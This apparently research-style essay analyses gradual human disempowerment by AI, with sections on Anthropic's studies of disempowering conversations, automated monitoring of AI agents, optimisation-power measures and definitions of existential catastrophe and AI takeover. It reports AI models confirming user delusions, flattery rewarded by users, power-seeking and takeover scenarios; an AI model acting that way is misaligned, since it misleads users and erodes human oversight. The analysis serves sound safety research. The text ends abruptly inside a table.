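Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of humans. If AI were well aligned, the people running the leading countries and companies would have truthful advisers warning them that they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of these leaders to make a deal. He guesses that all humans being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

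This disagreement is partly about what "alignment" means. Kulveit claims that the problem remains if aligned systems do roughly what their developers want, because developers and institutions can want things that are bad for people in general. He agrees that it would disappear if the systems did what humanity would want after careful reflection. One of his co-authors adds that people might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting their AI do as it pleases with whatever they controlled. Others would then feel pressure to accept similar terms to compete.

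Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the scenario himself. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with systems that don't seek power but use some resources for their own ends. To stay competitive, people have to use systems that give them a tiny amount of value and put more than 99% toward the systems' own ends. Most customers prefer flattering systems to truthful ones, and come to believe that the AI systems' projects are as worthwhile as anything else. Leaders don't coordinate to stop this, partly because their own lives aren't in danger and their ideology denies that anything is being lost.

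He found this more convincing than he expected, but still thinks such a large change is unlikely. Systems aligned well enough not to seek power could do a lot of research on the remaining misalignment, so this partly aligned state might not last. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes someone is willing to fund the research and use the results.

Whether this counts as misalignment matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the outcome. In Davidson's scenario, almost all the growth goes to ends that no person values, and in the concentrated version it serves a few people. He also describes a much better possibility, in which humans get more of what they want by handing decisions to AI systems that are wiser and less selfish than they are. Such a society would be aligned in Kulveit and colleagues' own sense, so they would have to explain why handing over control would still waste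 human potential.

### Delegation so far

Nobody has a good measure of gradual disempowerment across a whole society, and the available evidence covers smaller questions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. To protect privacy, Claude models screened and rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the ratings in a test set were within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly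 loose standard because "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

A severe risk of false beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

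The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had written and then regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so. Even a rate of 0.076% would amount to about 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million daily conversations.

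In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the mix of people submitting ratings may have changed. Users gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. This finding matters most for gradual disempowerment, because a company that trains its models to win approval could end up encouraging the behaviour that creates these risks, and users would experience it as better service.

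Sharma and colleagues say much less about influence over society. They assess whether someone's beliefs and actions in one conversation are accurate and their own, and a person can pass that test while having no say in how the economy develops. They suggest that people working with AI might outcompete people working alone and produce work that reflects human values less well. They offer this as a possible link to the larger scenario, without data to test it.

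AI companies' own work provides more direct evidence of delegation. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. In over 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that such measurements have no standard method and that companies may use AI to judge AI's work. The rise is probably too large to be a measurement error, but the exact figure isn't very reliable.

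Supervision is also becoming automated. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about 1 in 47,000. Another automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that AI labour would become too fast and extensive for humans to oversee closely. The company's staff have given up most of the checking, but they keep control because they can still change the monitors or stop the agents.

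Delegation is more limited elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* reported in February 2025 that people used Claude to work alongside them in 57% of cases and handed it the task in 43%. Among business customers, nearly eight in ten interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. These figures cover different users, so the gap between them isn't a trend. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a human longer. People therefore still had a reason to stay involved in long tasks at that point, though more capable models have since appeared.

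The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces code faster than people at Anthropic can review it, so human review has become the bottleneck. A reviewer who has to approve code can also reject it, so the delay preserves some human control, but it gives the company a reason to let AI systems do the reviewing.

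## What a rise in optimisation power does and does not measure

More code, output and discovery show that a society can do more, but not that anyone has reason to want what it does. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure of capability that takes account of what the agent wants. It starts from the agent's ranking of possible outcomes, called a preference ordering. Optimisation power is how far a process moves the world up such a ranking, measured by how unlikely it is that chance would produce a result at least as good.

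To calculate it, one counts the outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual outcome $x$, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and converts the fraction into bits:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

Each extra bit of optimisation power halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. If eight futures are possible, an agent that reaches its favourite scores 3 bits, because only one future in eight is that good. Its second choice scores 2 bits, its fourth scores 1 and its last scores 0.

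Counting treats every outcome as equally likely, and it doesn't work if there are infinitely many. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would probably happen if the agent did nothing:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

The scores stay the same if all eight futures are equally likely by default. But if the agent's favourite future had a 50% chance of happening anyway, reaching it scores only 1 bit.

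### One outcome, two scores

Suppose an AI can bring about any of the eight futures and picks its favourite. That future scores 3 bits by the AI's ranking. Its score by the human ranking depends on where humans place it.

| How humans rank the futures | AI's score | Humans' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the same order as the AI | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| With the AI's favourite second | 3 bits | 2 bits |
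| In an order unrelated to the AI's | 3 bits | 1.09 bits on average |
| In exactly the reverse order | 3 bits | 0 bits |

If the AI ranks outcomes in the reverse of the human order, every increase in its strength hurts humans. An AI that can achieve only its fourth choice leaves humans with their fifth, which is worth 0.68 bits to them. If it achieves its second choice, they get 0.19 bits, and if it achieves its first, they get none.

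If the orderings are unrelated, the AI's favourite could equally well fall anywhere in the human ranking, so the human score is on average the mean of the eight possible scores:

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{r=1}^{8}\log_2\frac{8}{r} \approx 1.09$$

Picking one of the futures at random would give humans the same average. The AI's strength makes no difference, because its first choice is no more likely to suit them than its fifth. Adding more futures hardly helps either. With a million of them, the AI's first choice scores about 20 bits by its own ordering, but the human average rises only to 1.44 bits, the same as for a random pick.

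A future drawn at random would be a disaster for humans, because they already live much better than they would by chance. Most possible arrangements of the Earth's atmosphere, for example, would kill them. If humans now have one of their thousand best futures out of a million, they have about 10 bits of optimisation power. They should expect to lose most of those bits if an AI with unrelated goals takes control, even if it isn't hostile to them.

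The AI's 3 bits and the humans' 1.09 bits are scores for a single result on two different rankings, so adding them does not give the world's total optimisation. The sum, 4.09 bits, is also more than the 3 bits that any ordering of only eight futures can give. Adding bits makes sense when the results are independent and one agent values both. For example, an agent that gets a one-in-eight result in each of two unrelated projects has a one-in-64 result overall, worth 6 bits. A claim that "total optimisation power" has risen a hundredfold therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies whose ordering to use.

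Merging everyone's orderings into one would give the claim a meaning, but there is no neutral way to do it. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses proofs of this kind and their consequences for AI. The best known, Arrow's theorem, shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of modest conditions, which include respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person's ranking always win. Anyone who merges human and AI orderings must give up one of these conditions or use further information, such as how strong each side's preferences are. They must also decide whether the AI's ordering should count at all.

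The ranking of outcomes can't come from physics either. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it into the position that saves the world gives off a tiny amount of waste heat, so the total disorder of the universe doesn't fall. The change is an improvement only because people care about the switch and not about the heat. Even the thermodynamic case for more intelligence depends on a ranking of this kind.

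### When a stronger AI helps humans

Humans can benefit from an AI that ranks outcomes differently from them, as long as the two rankings overlap. An AI that wants to explore the galaxy needs cheap energy and better science, which people could use too. The overlap may not last, though. *Convergence and Compromise* describes how moral views that agree today could diverge as technology improves. People who think a good life consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of getting what one wants can both support better health and higher incomes. But once everyone has plenty of these, and technology can produce very specific kinds of life, the first group might favour something close to undifferentiated bliss, which might leave people with few desires to satisfy.

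Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simple example in which gains can come before losses. The value of the world is happiness plus beauty, $x + y$, but an optimiser maximises only happiness. Resources are limited, so $2^x + 2^y$ can't exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below 0. Suppose both start at 2, for a total of 4. The optimiser can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which brings the total to 6. After that it can get more happiness only by giving up beauty, and it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is slightly better than the starting total but well below the earlier 6. If both had started at 3, the world would have ended up worse than it began.

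An observer who visited this world at its peak would have seen only improvement. Good results from AI so far are therefore weak evidence about what a much stronger system with the same goals would do.

Neth's example illustrates a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If everything valuable uses up resources, a process that maximises only some valuable things will eventually push all the others to their lowest possible level, since the resources they use could go to the things it maximises. Neth points out that this need not leave the world worse off than before, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable. The world would end up worse off if some neglected thing, plausibly human survival, matters so much that no future with it at its minimum would be as good as the present. The theorem covers where the process ends up but not how long it takes, so a long period of real benefits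 could come first.

A protected share can prevent the later losses. If a law in Neth's example kept beauty from falling below 2, the optimiser would have to stop at the peak, with a total of 6. Similarly, a small but secure share of a much larger economy could leave people richer than before. The protection has to hold against a system that would gain by removing it and is increasingly able to do so.

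Trade helps for a similar reason, because people can refuse a deal that would leave them worse off. Suppose the orderings of the eight futures are unrelated, but humans can veto any of the four they like least. The AI then picks its favourite of the remaining four, and the average human score rises from 1.09 bits to 1.85. The AI's average falls from 3 bits to 2.34, so it has a reason to respect the veto only if it has no choice or wants something from humans in return. If the orderings are exactly reversed, no deal among these futures is possible, because any change that one side prefers is worse for the other.

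### Faults in the measure

The choice of default distribution can determine the score. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) quotes a criticism that uses one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure the friend's optimisation power, one compares the arrival with what would happen if the friend turned at random, though nobody believes the friend would do that. To construct this default, one has to ignore the friend's skill while keeping everything else one knows about the situation, which requires knowing beforehand which part is the agent.

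The same problem is much worse for a whole civilisation. Any world with living people in it scores an enormous number of bits by a human ordering if the baseline is a random arrangement of atoms. But an AI-run world might score less than 1 bit against the futures that humans could have expected to build by themselves, which would put it in the worse half of them. Judging a loss of control requires this second comparison, and so a forecast of the human-run future. Such forecasts are mostly guesswork, and an optimist and a pessimist about human government could give the same AI-run world very different scores.

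The measure also ignores how hard a result was to reach. In a discussion under Yudkowsky's essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), a commenter called Toby compares two tasks that each require a string of 10 million ones and zeros. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be an audio file of a nice song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though composing a song is much harder than the first task, which takes a few lines of code.

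Yudkowsky replies that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once. An agent guessing at random, and told only whether each guess was right, would find it harder than the second. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of how rare a result is. But he concedes that bits don't measure effort or skill, and he thinks measuring those requires a more complicated notion built on top of bits.

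Yudkowsky also wants to take resources into account. Otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers, despite having had 3.85 billion years and a vast number of experiments. He suggests dividing the bits by the resources used, but admits that this is "handwaving", since time, memory and materials have no common unit. The economist Robin Hanson had asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't equate intelligence with raw bits, and uses the word only for efficient optimisation across many domains. Hanson's question matters for gradual disempowerment because if AI systems come to own the land and factories, their score will rise even if they get no smarter, and part of the rise will be influence that humans have lost.

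Comparisons between agents with different goals are unreliable even when everyone agrees on the default. An agent that would be fully satisfied with any of four futures out of eight can score at most 1 bit, while an agent that would be fully satisfied with only one can score 3. A rise in bits could therefore come from fussier goals, without anyone being more satisfied.

Finally, the measure depends on the order of outcomes but not on how much better one is than another. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three outcomes, equally likely by default and worth 0, 3 and 4. A plan that guarantees the middle one has an expected value of 3, while a coin flip between the best and the worst has an expected value of 2. Yet the safe plan scores 0.58 bits and the coin flip averages 0.79. Someone who judged AI policy by bits would sometimes choose a gamble that is worse on average, which is a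 serious fault if the worst outcome is the end of humanity.

*Optimisation Measures* lists six conditions that a measure without this fault might meet, such as always rising when expected value rises, and proves that any measure meeting all six is expected value on a different scale. Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops one condition. It measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would achieve a result at least as good, so an agent gets no credit for wasted effort. It still requires specifying a default and whose preferences count.

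### Measures meant to be neutral between goals

One way to avoid choosing an ordering is to average over a great many tasks. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence in this way. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, gives their formula for an agent $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. An agent scores well by earning high rewards in many environments, whatever each one rewards.

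The weights are not fully neutral, because they depend on the length of a program, which varies with the language used to write it. Hibbard proves that for any environment there is a language that gives that environment a weight of one half and all the others together almost none. If someone chose an environment that rewards making paperclips, an agent that is good only at making paperclips could be rated more intelligent than one that excels at everything else. Weighting every environment equally doesn't work either, because Hibbard shows that all agents then get exactly the same score in a finite version of the model where no state of the world ever recurs. Across all those environments, the past is no guide to the future, so learning doesn't help. He concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments that resemble the physical world.

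Even with sensible weights, Legg and Hutter's measure describes how well an agent would do at tasks that reward it for success. An AI could score very high and use its intelligence for something nobody else values. The score therefore helps predict whether AI systems would succeed at what they try to do, but it is little help in predicting how people would fare.

The AI researcher Alex Turner uses a similar average to define power. An agent's power in a given situation is roughly how well it could achieve a goal from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose a path forks, and two of the eight futures can be reached from the left branch and six from the right. If each future is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, the best one on the left is worth 0.67 on average and the best one on the right 0.86, so an agent has more power on the right. The best of all eight futures is also on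 the right three times out of four. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in many simple decision problems, keeping more options open is best for most possible goals.

This result is weaker than the claim that AI systems will grab resources. *Instrumental Convergence?* finds that agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards having more choices later, leaving less to chance and keeping their desires unchanged. It finds no such bias towards acquiring resources or the other means on Bostrom's list. Turner's theorem also concerns agents that pursue a given goal perfectly. He has since warned against treating training rewards as the goals of the resulting system, because rewards work more like adjustments to what the system learns.

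Turner's definition of power does not favour any particular goal, but it does depend on whose power is being measured. In one of his examples, someone seizes a settlement and hires guards to keep the previous owner out. The new occupant can now do many things with the land, including give it back, while the previous owner can do very little with it. An AI that controls the economy might similarly be able to give people everything they want, and that ability would count towards its power even if the AI never used it. To know how humans are doing, one has to measure what they can achieve from their own position.

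Turner also distinguishes catastrophes for nearly every goal, which he calls objective catastrophes, from catastrophes for particular values. After an asteroid strike, for example, humans, AI systems and even trout can achieve much less, whatever their goals. A single tied shoelace is a catastrophe only for an agent with unusual values, such as one that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoelace. Turner thinks that most human catastrophes are objective, because people usually lose energy, time or resources that they could use for almost anything.

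A world run by AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. Humans have lost much of their power, while the AI systems have gained power. If there are billions of AI agents with many different goals, most agents may be able to achieve more than before. One commenter on Turner's work noticed that an AI that carefully avoided objective catastrophes could therefore still have a reason to take control from humanity. Turner agreed that AI systems should not use the concept of objective catastrophe as a target.

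### How fragile human values are

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" argues that human value might be almost entirely lost if AI systems pushed the world very far up a preference ordering that was close to the human one but not the same. His main example is boredom. An AI might share nearly all human values but lack the wish to avoid repetition. It might then find the best possible experience and replay it for ever, across as much of the universe as it could reach, and this outcome would rank extremely high in its own ordering.

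*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) supports part of this argument. It surveys research from moral psychology, neuroeconomics and the psychology of motivation, and concludes that human values are complex and hard to specify. An AI built from a written list of values would therefore probably lack some human values. This is less worrying for language models, which learn from enormous numbers of human examples instead of a list. However, a model that recognises a value may not be motivated by it.

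But values can be complex without being fragile. A missing part ruins everything only if the other parts are worthless without it. Suppose a good future has three ingredients, each at level 10. Losing one reduces the future's value from 30 to 20 if that value is the sum of the ingredients, but from 1,000 to 0 if it is their product. The boredom example is persuasive because variety seems to work like the second case, in that pleasure and beauty are worth much less when every moment is the same. It is harder to believe that every human value works this way, since a future without humour would be sad but probably not worthless.

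Turner offers another reason to think human value is more robust. He argues that much of what people care about adds up across time and space, so something bad in one place doesn't stop them from making things better elsewhere. Given energy, time and competence, they can build a good future in many ways. One reader objected that people mind extreme suffering so much that a large enough atrocity might outweigh a great deal of good elsewhere. Such an atrocity would lower the total, but people could still improve it.

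Turner's argument explicitly assumes that humans have power, so it is little reassurance about a world where they have lost it, unless the AI systems leave them some resources of their own. If an AI replayed one experience everywhere, people would have nowhere left to improve. But if humans kept a secure part of the universe, they could use it to make much of what they value, even if everything beyond it was worthless to them.

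Another reader suggested that the wish for variety may be useful rather than arbitrary, because boredom leads people to explore and learn, which makes them better able to cope with whatever happens next. Turner agreed that evolution probably favoured some human values because they help people keep their options open. If so, AI systems that had to survive in an unpredictable world might develop something like boredom for the same reason. But they would need it less once they were secure, which is also when they would be most able to fill the universe with a single experience.

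In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Turner was much more pessimistic about systems that consider every future they could bring about and choose the best. He thought that only a very small set of objectives would lead such a system to avoid catastrophe. But he doubted that humans pursue their goals this way. If AI systems pursue theirs as loosely as people do, they may never optimise for any single ranking of futures so strongly that a value missing from it ruins the result.

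## Choosing a definition of catastrophe

An AI-run world could contain less of what people value than a human-run world without being a catastrophe. Definitions differ on how much less it must contain to count as one, and some count the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe even if nothing else is missing. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares definitions based on extinction, the value an event actually destroys, the expected value it destroys, and the potential it destroys.

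### Extinction

The simplest definition is the extinction of the human species. Greaves, a philosopher, points out that humanity will eventually die out even if things go well, because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction could be a catastrophe. She also sees no cause for concern if humans slowly evolve into another species. She therefore refines the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. Under this definition, people living on other planets would count as survivors if the Earth became uninhabitable, but an unrelated alien civilisation would not.

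Even the improved version leaves out some outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war that permanently reduces humanity to subsistence. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the regime had already done most of the damage.

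Some writers still prefer extinction because it is clear. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes it as the main meaning of the term because people often use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. But the paper wrongly describes Carlsmith as giving no definition and as concerned with disempowerment that ends in extinction. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take, and his argument includes disempowerment that leaves everyone alive.

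Under the extinction definition, the opening example wouldn't be a catastrophe even if the AI systems kept billions of people in misery forever. This definition is therefore too narrow for judging a loss of control.

### Value lost and expected value lost

Greaves next considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. To give "fraction" a meaning, she measures that value by how much better the future would be than one in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. This assumes that premature extinction would be very bad. People who deny this, for example because they think preventing suffering matters far more than adding happiness, would need a different benchmark.

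If catastrophe is defined by the value an event actually destroys, nobody can be sure at the time whether one has happened. An AI takeover might look permanent but collapse after ten years. The definition can also count seemingly harmless acts as catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road changes who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might become a tyrant who rules the world forever. Greaves doesn't think this would lead to bad decisions, since nobody could have predicted the tyrant and refusing to help could equally have led to one. But this odd result is a reason to define catastrophe by what people should have expected given their evidence.

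The expected-value definition does this. An event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,\big(E[V] - E_X[V]\big)$$

Here $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future on present evidence, $E_C[V]$ is its expected value if $C$ happens, and $E_X[V]$ is its expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct now. The threshold $\alpha$ is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept is vague.

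Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Without this requirement, if a sadist created an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life then returned to normal, that might count as an existential catastrophe, because the suffering could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves doesn't deny that this would be terrible, but she thinks a definition might reasonably focus on realistic dangers, which involve lasting losses.

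It is not obvious what it means for an event to lower expected value. In the case Greaves calls "secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. People reasonably hope to overthrow it, but powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Suppose that everyone else's evidence supports a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 5 if it is and 80 if it isn't. The expected value on that evidence is 72.5. If people then discover the truth, the expected value on their new evidence is 5, which is 93% lower, so the discovery itself seems to have been an existential catastrophe.

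Greaves thinks it is more natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over and that people found out later. She gets this result with counterfactual imaging, which changes the probabilities of things the event would cause but not of things it would only reveal. Discovering that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the probability stays at 10% and the expected value at 72.5. The same reasoning applies to gradual disempowerment. If humans permanently lost their influence in one decade and noticed in the next, the catastrophe, if it was one, happened in the first.

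Imaging also avoids one of the problems Carlsmith raises with defining catastrophe by expected value. He notes that learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe, because there would be less room for a good future. Under imaging it wouldn't count, because learning the universe's size doesn't change it. Carlsmith also worries that someone has to decide how much thought and evidence should go into the probabilities, and imaging doesn't remove that problem.

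Greaves also considers using objective chances instead of anyone's evidence, and comparing the expected value at two dates. She finds this more complicated, because one must choose which science to take the chances from. But it suits gradual disempowerment well. Suppose that ten successive handovers of control each destroy a fifth of the remaining expected value. Each loss is well below a 50% threshold, but together they destroy 89%. Comparing the expected value before the first handover with that after the last would identify a catastrophe that is easy to miss when looking at one event at a time.

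### Lost potential

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe in terms of potential. Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". For Ord, losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, which might contain no humans, no civilisation, or a terrible form of civilisation with little or no value. The civilisation in the opening example is locked in, but nothing in the description shows that it has little value.

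Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure potential. One simple measure is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this with a case she calls "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will last until humanity dies out unless people overthrow it, which they have about a 1% chance of doing. By that measure, humanity's potential would be intact because the best possible future is as good as it was before, yet the takeover looks like a clear existential catastrophe.

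This problem is even worse for AI takeover. Carlsmith observes that very good futures stay open to a future regime or AI system in the sense that it could choose them, much as he could choose to jump out of a window. AI systems running a vast economy could give humans a wonderful life if they wanted to. If humanity's potential includes every future that whoever is in power could choose, almost no takeover would reduce it, however little the systems cared about people.

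Ord also mentions measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are bad because humanity can't be expected to follow such a policy afterwards. She concludes that a sensible measure has to weight each future by its probability, which makes lost potential the same as lost expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had reached a similar conclusion by considering a regime that people have a slight chance of escaping. Whether this is an existential catastrophe is unclear under Bostrom's definition, because the loss isn't permanent if people do escape. Under a definition based on lost expected value, the takeover is one existential catastrophe, and if the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second.

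*Democratising Risk* raises a more basic objection, that the most widely read works in this literature assume a future with the most advanced technology possible would contain enormous value, and treat failing to reach it as an existential catastrophe. On that assumption, it might be a catastrophe if people stayed in control and lived contentedly on Earth for ever, and a success if AI systems filled the galaxy. The expected-value definition is less open to this objection because it compares an event with what we can now expect, not with the best future imaginable. But it still requires a view about what is valuable, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave to the reader by using "value" to mean whatever we care about.

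### Who counts as humanity

All of these definitions refer to humanity or to intelligent life from Earth, so it matters whether those terms include AI systems. Greaves reads "humanity" as short for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life. She thinks human extinction would be worse than the extinction of other species, even from an impartial point of view, because humans have an unusual capacity for well-being and enough intelligence to raise their living standards and perhaps settle other planets. If AI systems had both qualities, it might not be a catastrophe if they replaced us as the dominant form of life.

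Ord also reads the word broadly, but for a different reason. Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, so if they vanished, nothing would be left to push the world towards what is best or just. He therefore includes any new moral agents that humans create.

An AI system could be sentient without being a moral agent, or the reverse. It might feel great joy and be indifferent to moral argument, or respond to moral argument and feel nothing. The first kind of system fits Greaves's description of humanity better, and the second fits Ord's. Greaves adds that even a takeover by non-sentient AI that ended in human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe, if the AI then created many other beings who lived well. So on her view, the AI systems in the opening example wouldn't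 have to be conscious for their world to be a good one.

A narrower reading is also common. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that Bostrom's wording covers all Earth-originating intelligent life, but deliberately refers to "humanity" instead. It cites Ord for this choice, although Ord's "humanity" includes our successors. Two people could therefore agree that an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's potential, but disagree about whether a flourishing world of AI successors would count as one, because they use "humanity" differently.

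The broad reading doesn't make replacement either good or catastrophic by definition, so one has to ask what the successors would do.

### The threshold in numbers

Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and the present expected future is worth 100. AI systems then take permanent control of civilisation. With probability $p$ they build a future worth 150, and otherwise they build one worth 5. These numbers are invented, but they show how the definition works. The expected value after the takeover is

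$$150p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 145p$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if it leaves less than 50, which happens when $p$ is below $45/145$, or about 0.31. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it must leave less than 10, so $p$ must be below $5/145$, or about 0.034.

| $p$ | Expected value after takeover | Change | Catastrophe at $\alpha = 0.5$? | Catastrophe at $\alpha = 0.9$? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
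| 0.02 | 7.9 | −92.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 34 | −66 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | −22.5 | No | No |
| 0.8 | 121 | +21 | No | No |
| 1 | 150 | +50 | No | No |

The takeover makes the future worse in expectation whenever $p$ is below about 0.66, so between 0.31 and 0.66 it is bad but not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. At $p = 0.5$, for example, there is an even chance of a future worth only 5, which most people would very much want to prevent. Someone who defined catastrophe by the value actually destroyed could say the takeover had a 50% chance of being one, assuming humans would otherwise have achieved the 100.

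For this reason, the label "catastrophe" is a poor guide to how much is at stake. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, and that many actions could greatly affect the long-term future in other ways. In the example, raising $p$ from 0.30 to 0.32 means the takeover no longer counts as a catastrophe at the lower threshold, but adds only 2.9 to its expected value. Raising $p$ from 0.4 to 0.9 adds 72.5 without changing the label.

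It is also unclear which $p$ to use. Suppose that AI systems are equally likely to have good or bad goals, but that those with bad goals are nine times as likely to seize power. Systems with good goals would then account for only one seizure in ten, which suggests a $p$ of 0.1 and an expected value of 19.5. But seizing power is evidence of a system's goals and doesn't cause them, so Greaves's imaging seems to leave $p$ at 0.5 and the expected value at 77.5. At the lower threshold, the choice between these values of $p$ determines whether the event is a catastrophe. The figure of 19.5 is more useful for deciding how much to fear a takeover. Imaging can also produce that figure if one describes the event more narrowly, as a takeover by the kind of system that would attempt one.

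### When a takeover would be a eucatastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduced the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that leaves the future with much more expected value than before, the opposite of an existential catastrophe. They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and their main example is the origin of life. Greaves is more specific about the size of the gain, requiring it to be at least comparable to the existing expected value.

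In the example above, even a takeover that was certain to go well would add only 50 to a future already worth 100. Whether half is "comparable" is a matter of judgment, but if the gain has to be at least as large as the existing value, the takeover can't be a eucatastrophe for any $p$. It could be one if AI systems could build something much better. If the good outcome were worth 300 instead of 150, the takeover would at least double the expected value when $p$ was about 0.66 or more.

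A takeover could also be an existential eucatastrophe if the human future were worth less. Suppose that a pessimist values the present expected future at 40 and agrees with everything else in the original example. With $p = 0.6$, a takeover leaves 92. For the pessimist, this is a gain of 52, while for someone who values the present future at 100, it is a loss of 8. They disagree only about how well humans would do without the AI systems.

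A eucatastrophe could also follow a takeover. If $p$ is 0.3, a takeover lowers the expected value from 100 to 48.5, which is a catastrophe at the lower threshold. If the systems' goals were still unsettled and later changed for the better, so that the future was worth 150, the gain of 101.5 would be a eucatastrophe. But if the goals had been good all along and people only found out later, the discovery would not be a eucatastrophe, just as discovering a secret lock-in is not a catastrophe.

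Greaves uses an abstract model to show a stranger consequence of the expected-value definition. An event that everyone has good reason to expect can't lower the present expected value by much, because that value already reflects how likely the event is. Suppose the future is worth 20 if AI systems take over and 120 if they don't.

| Probability of takeover | Present expected value | Share lost if it happens | Gain if people prevent it |
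| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
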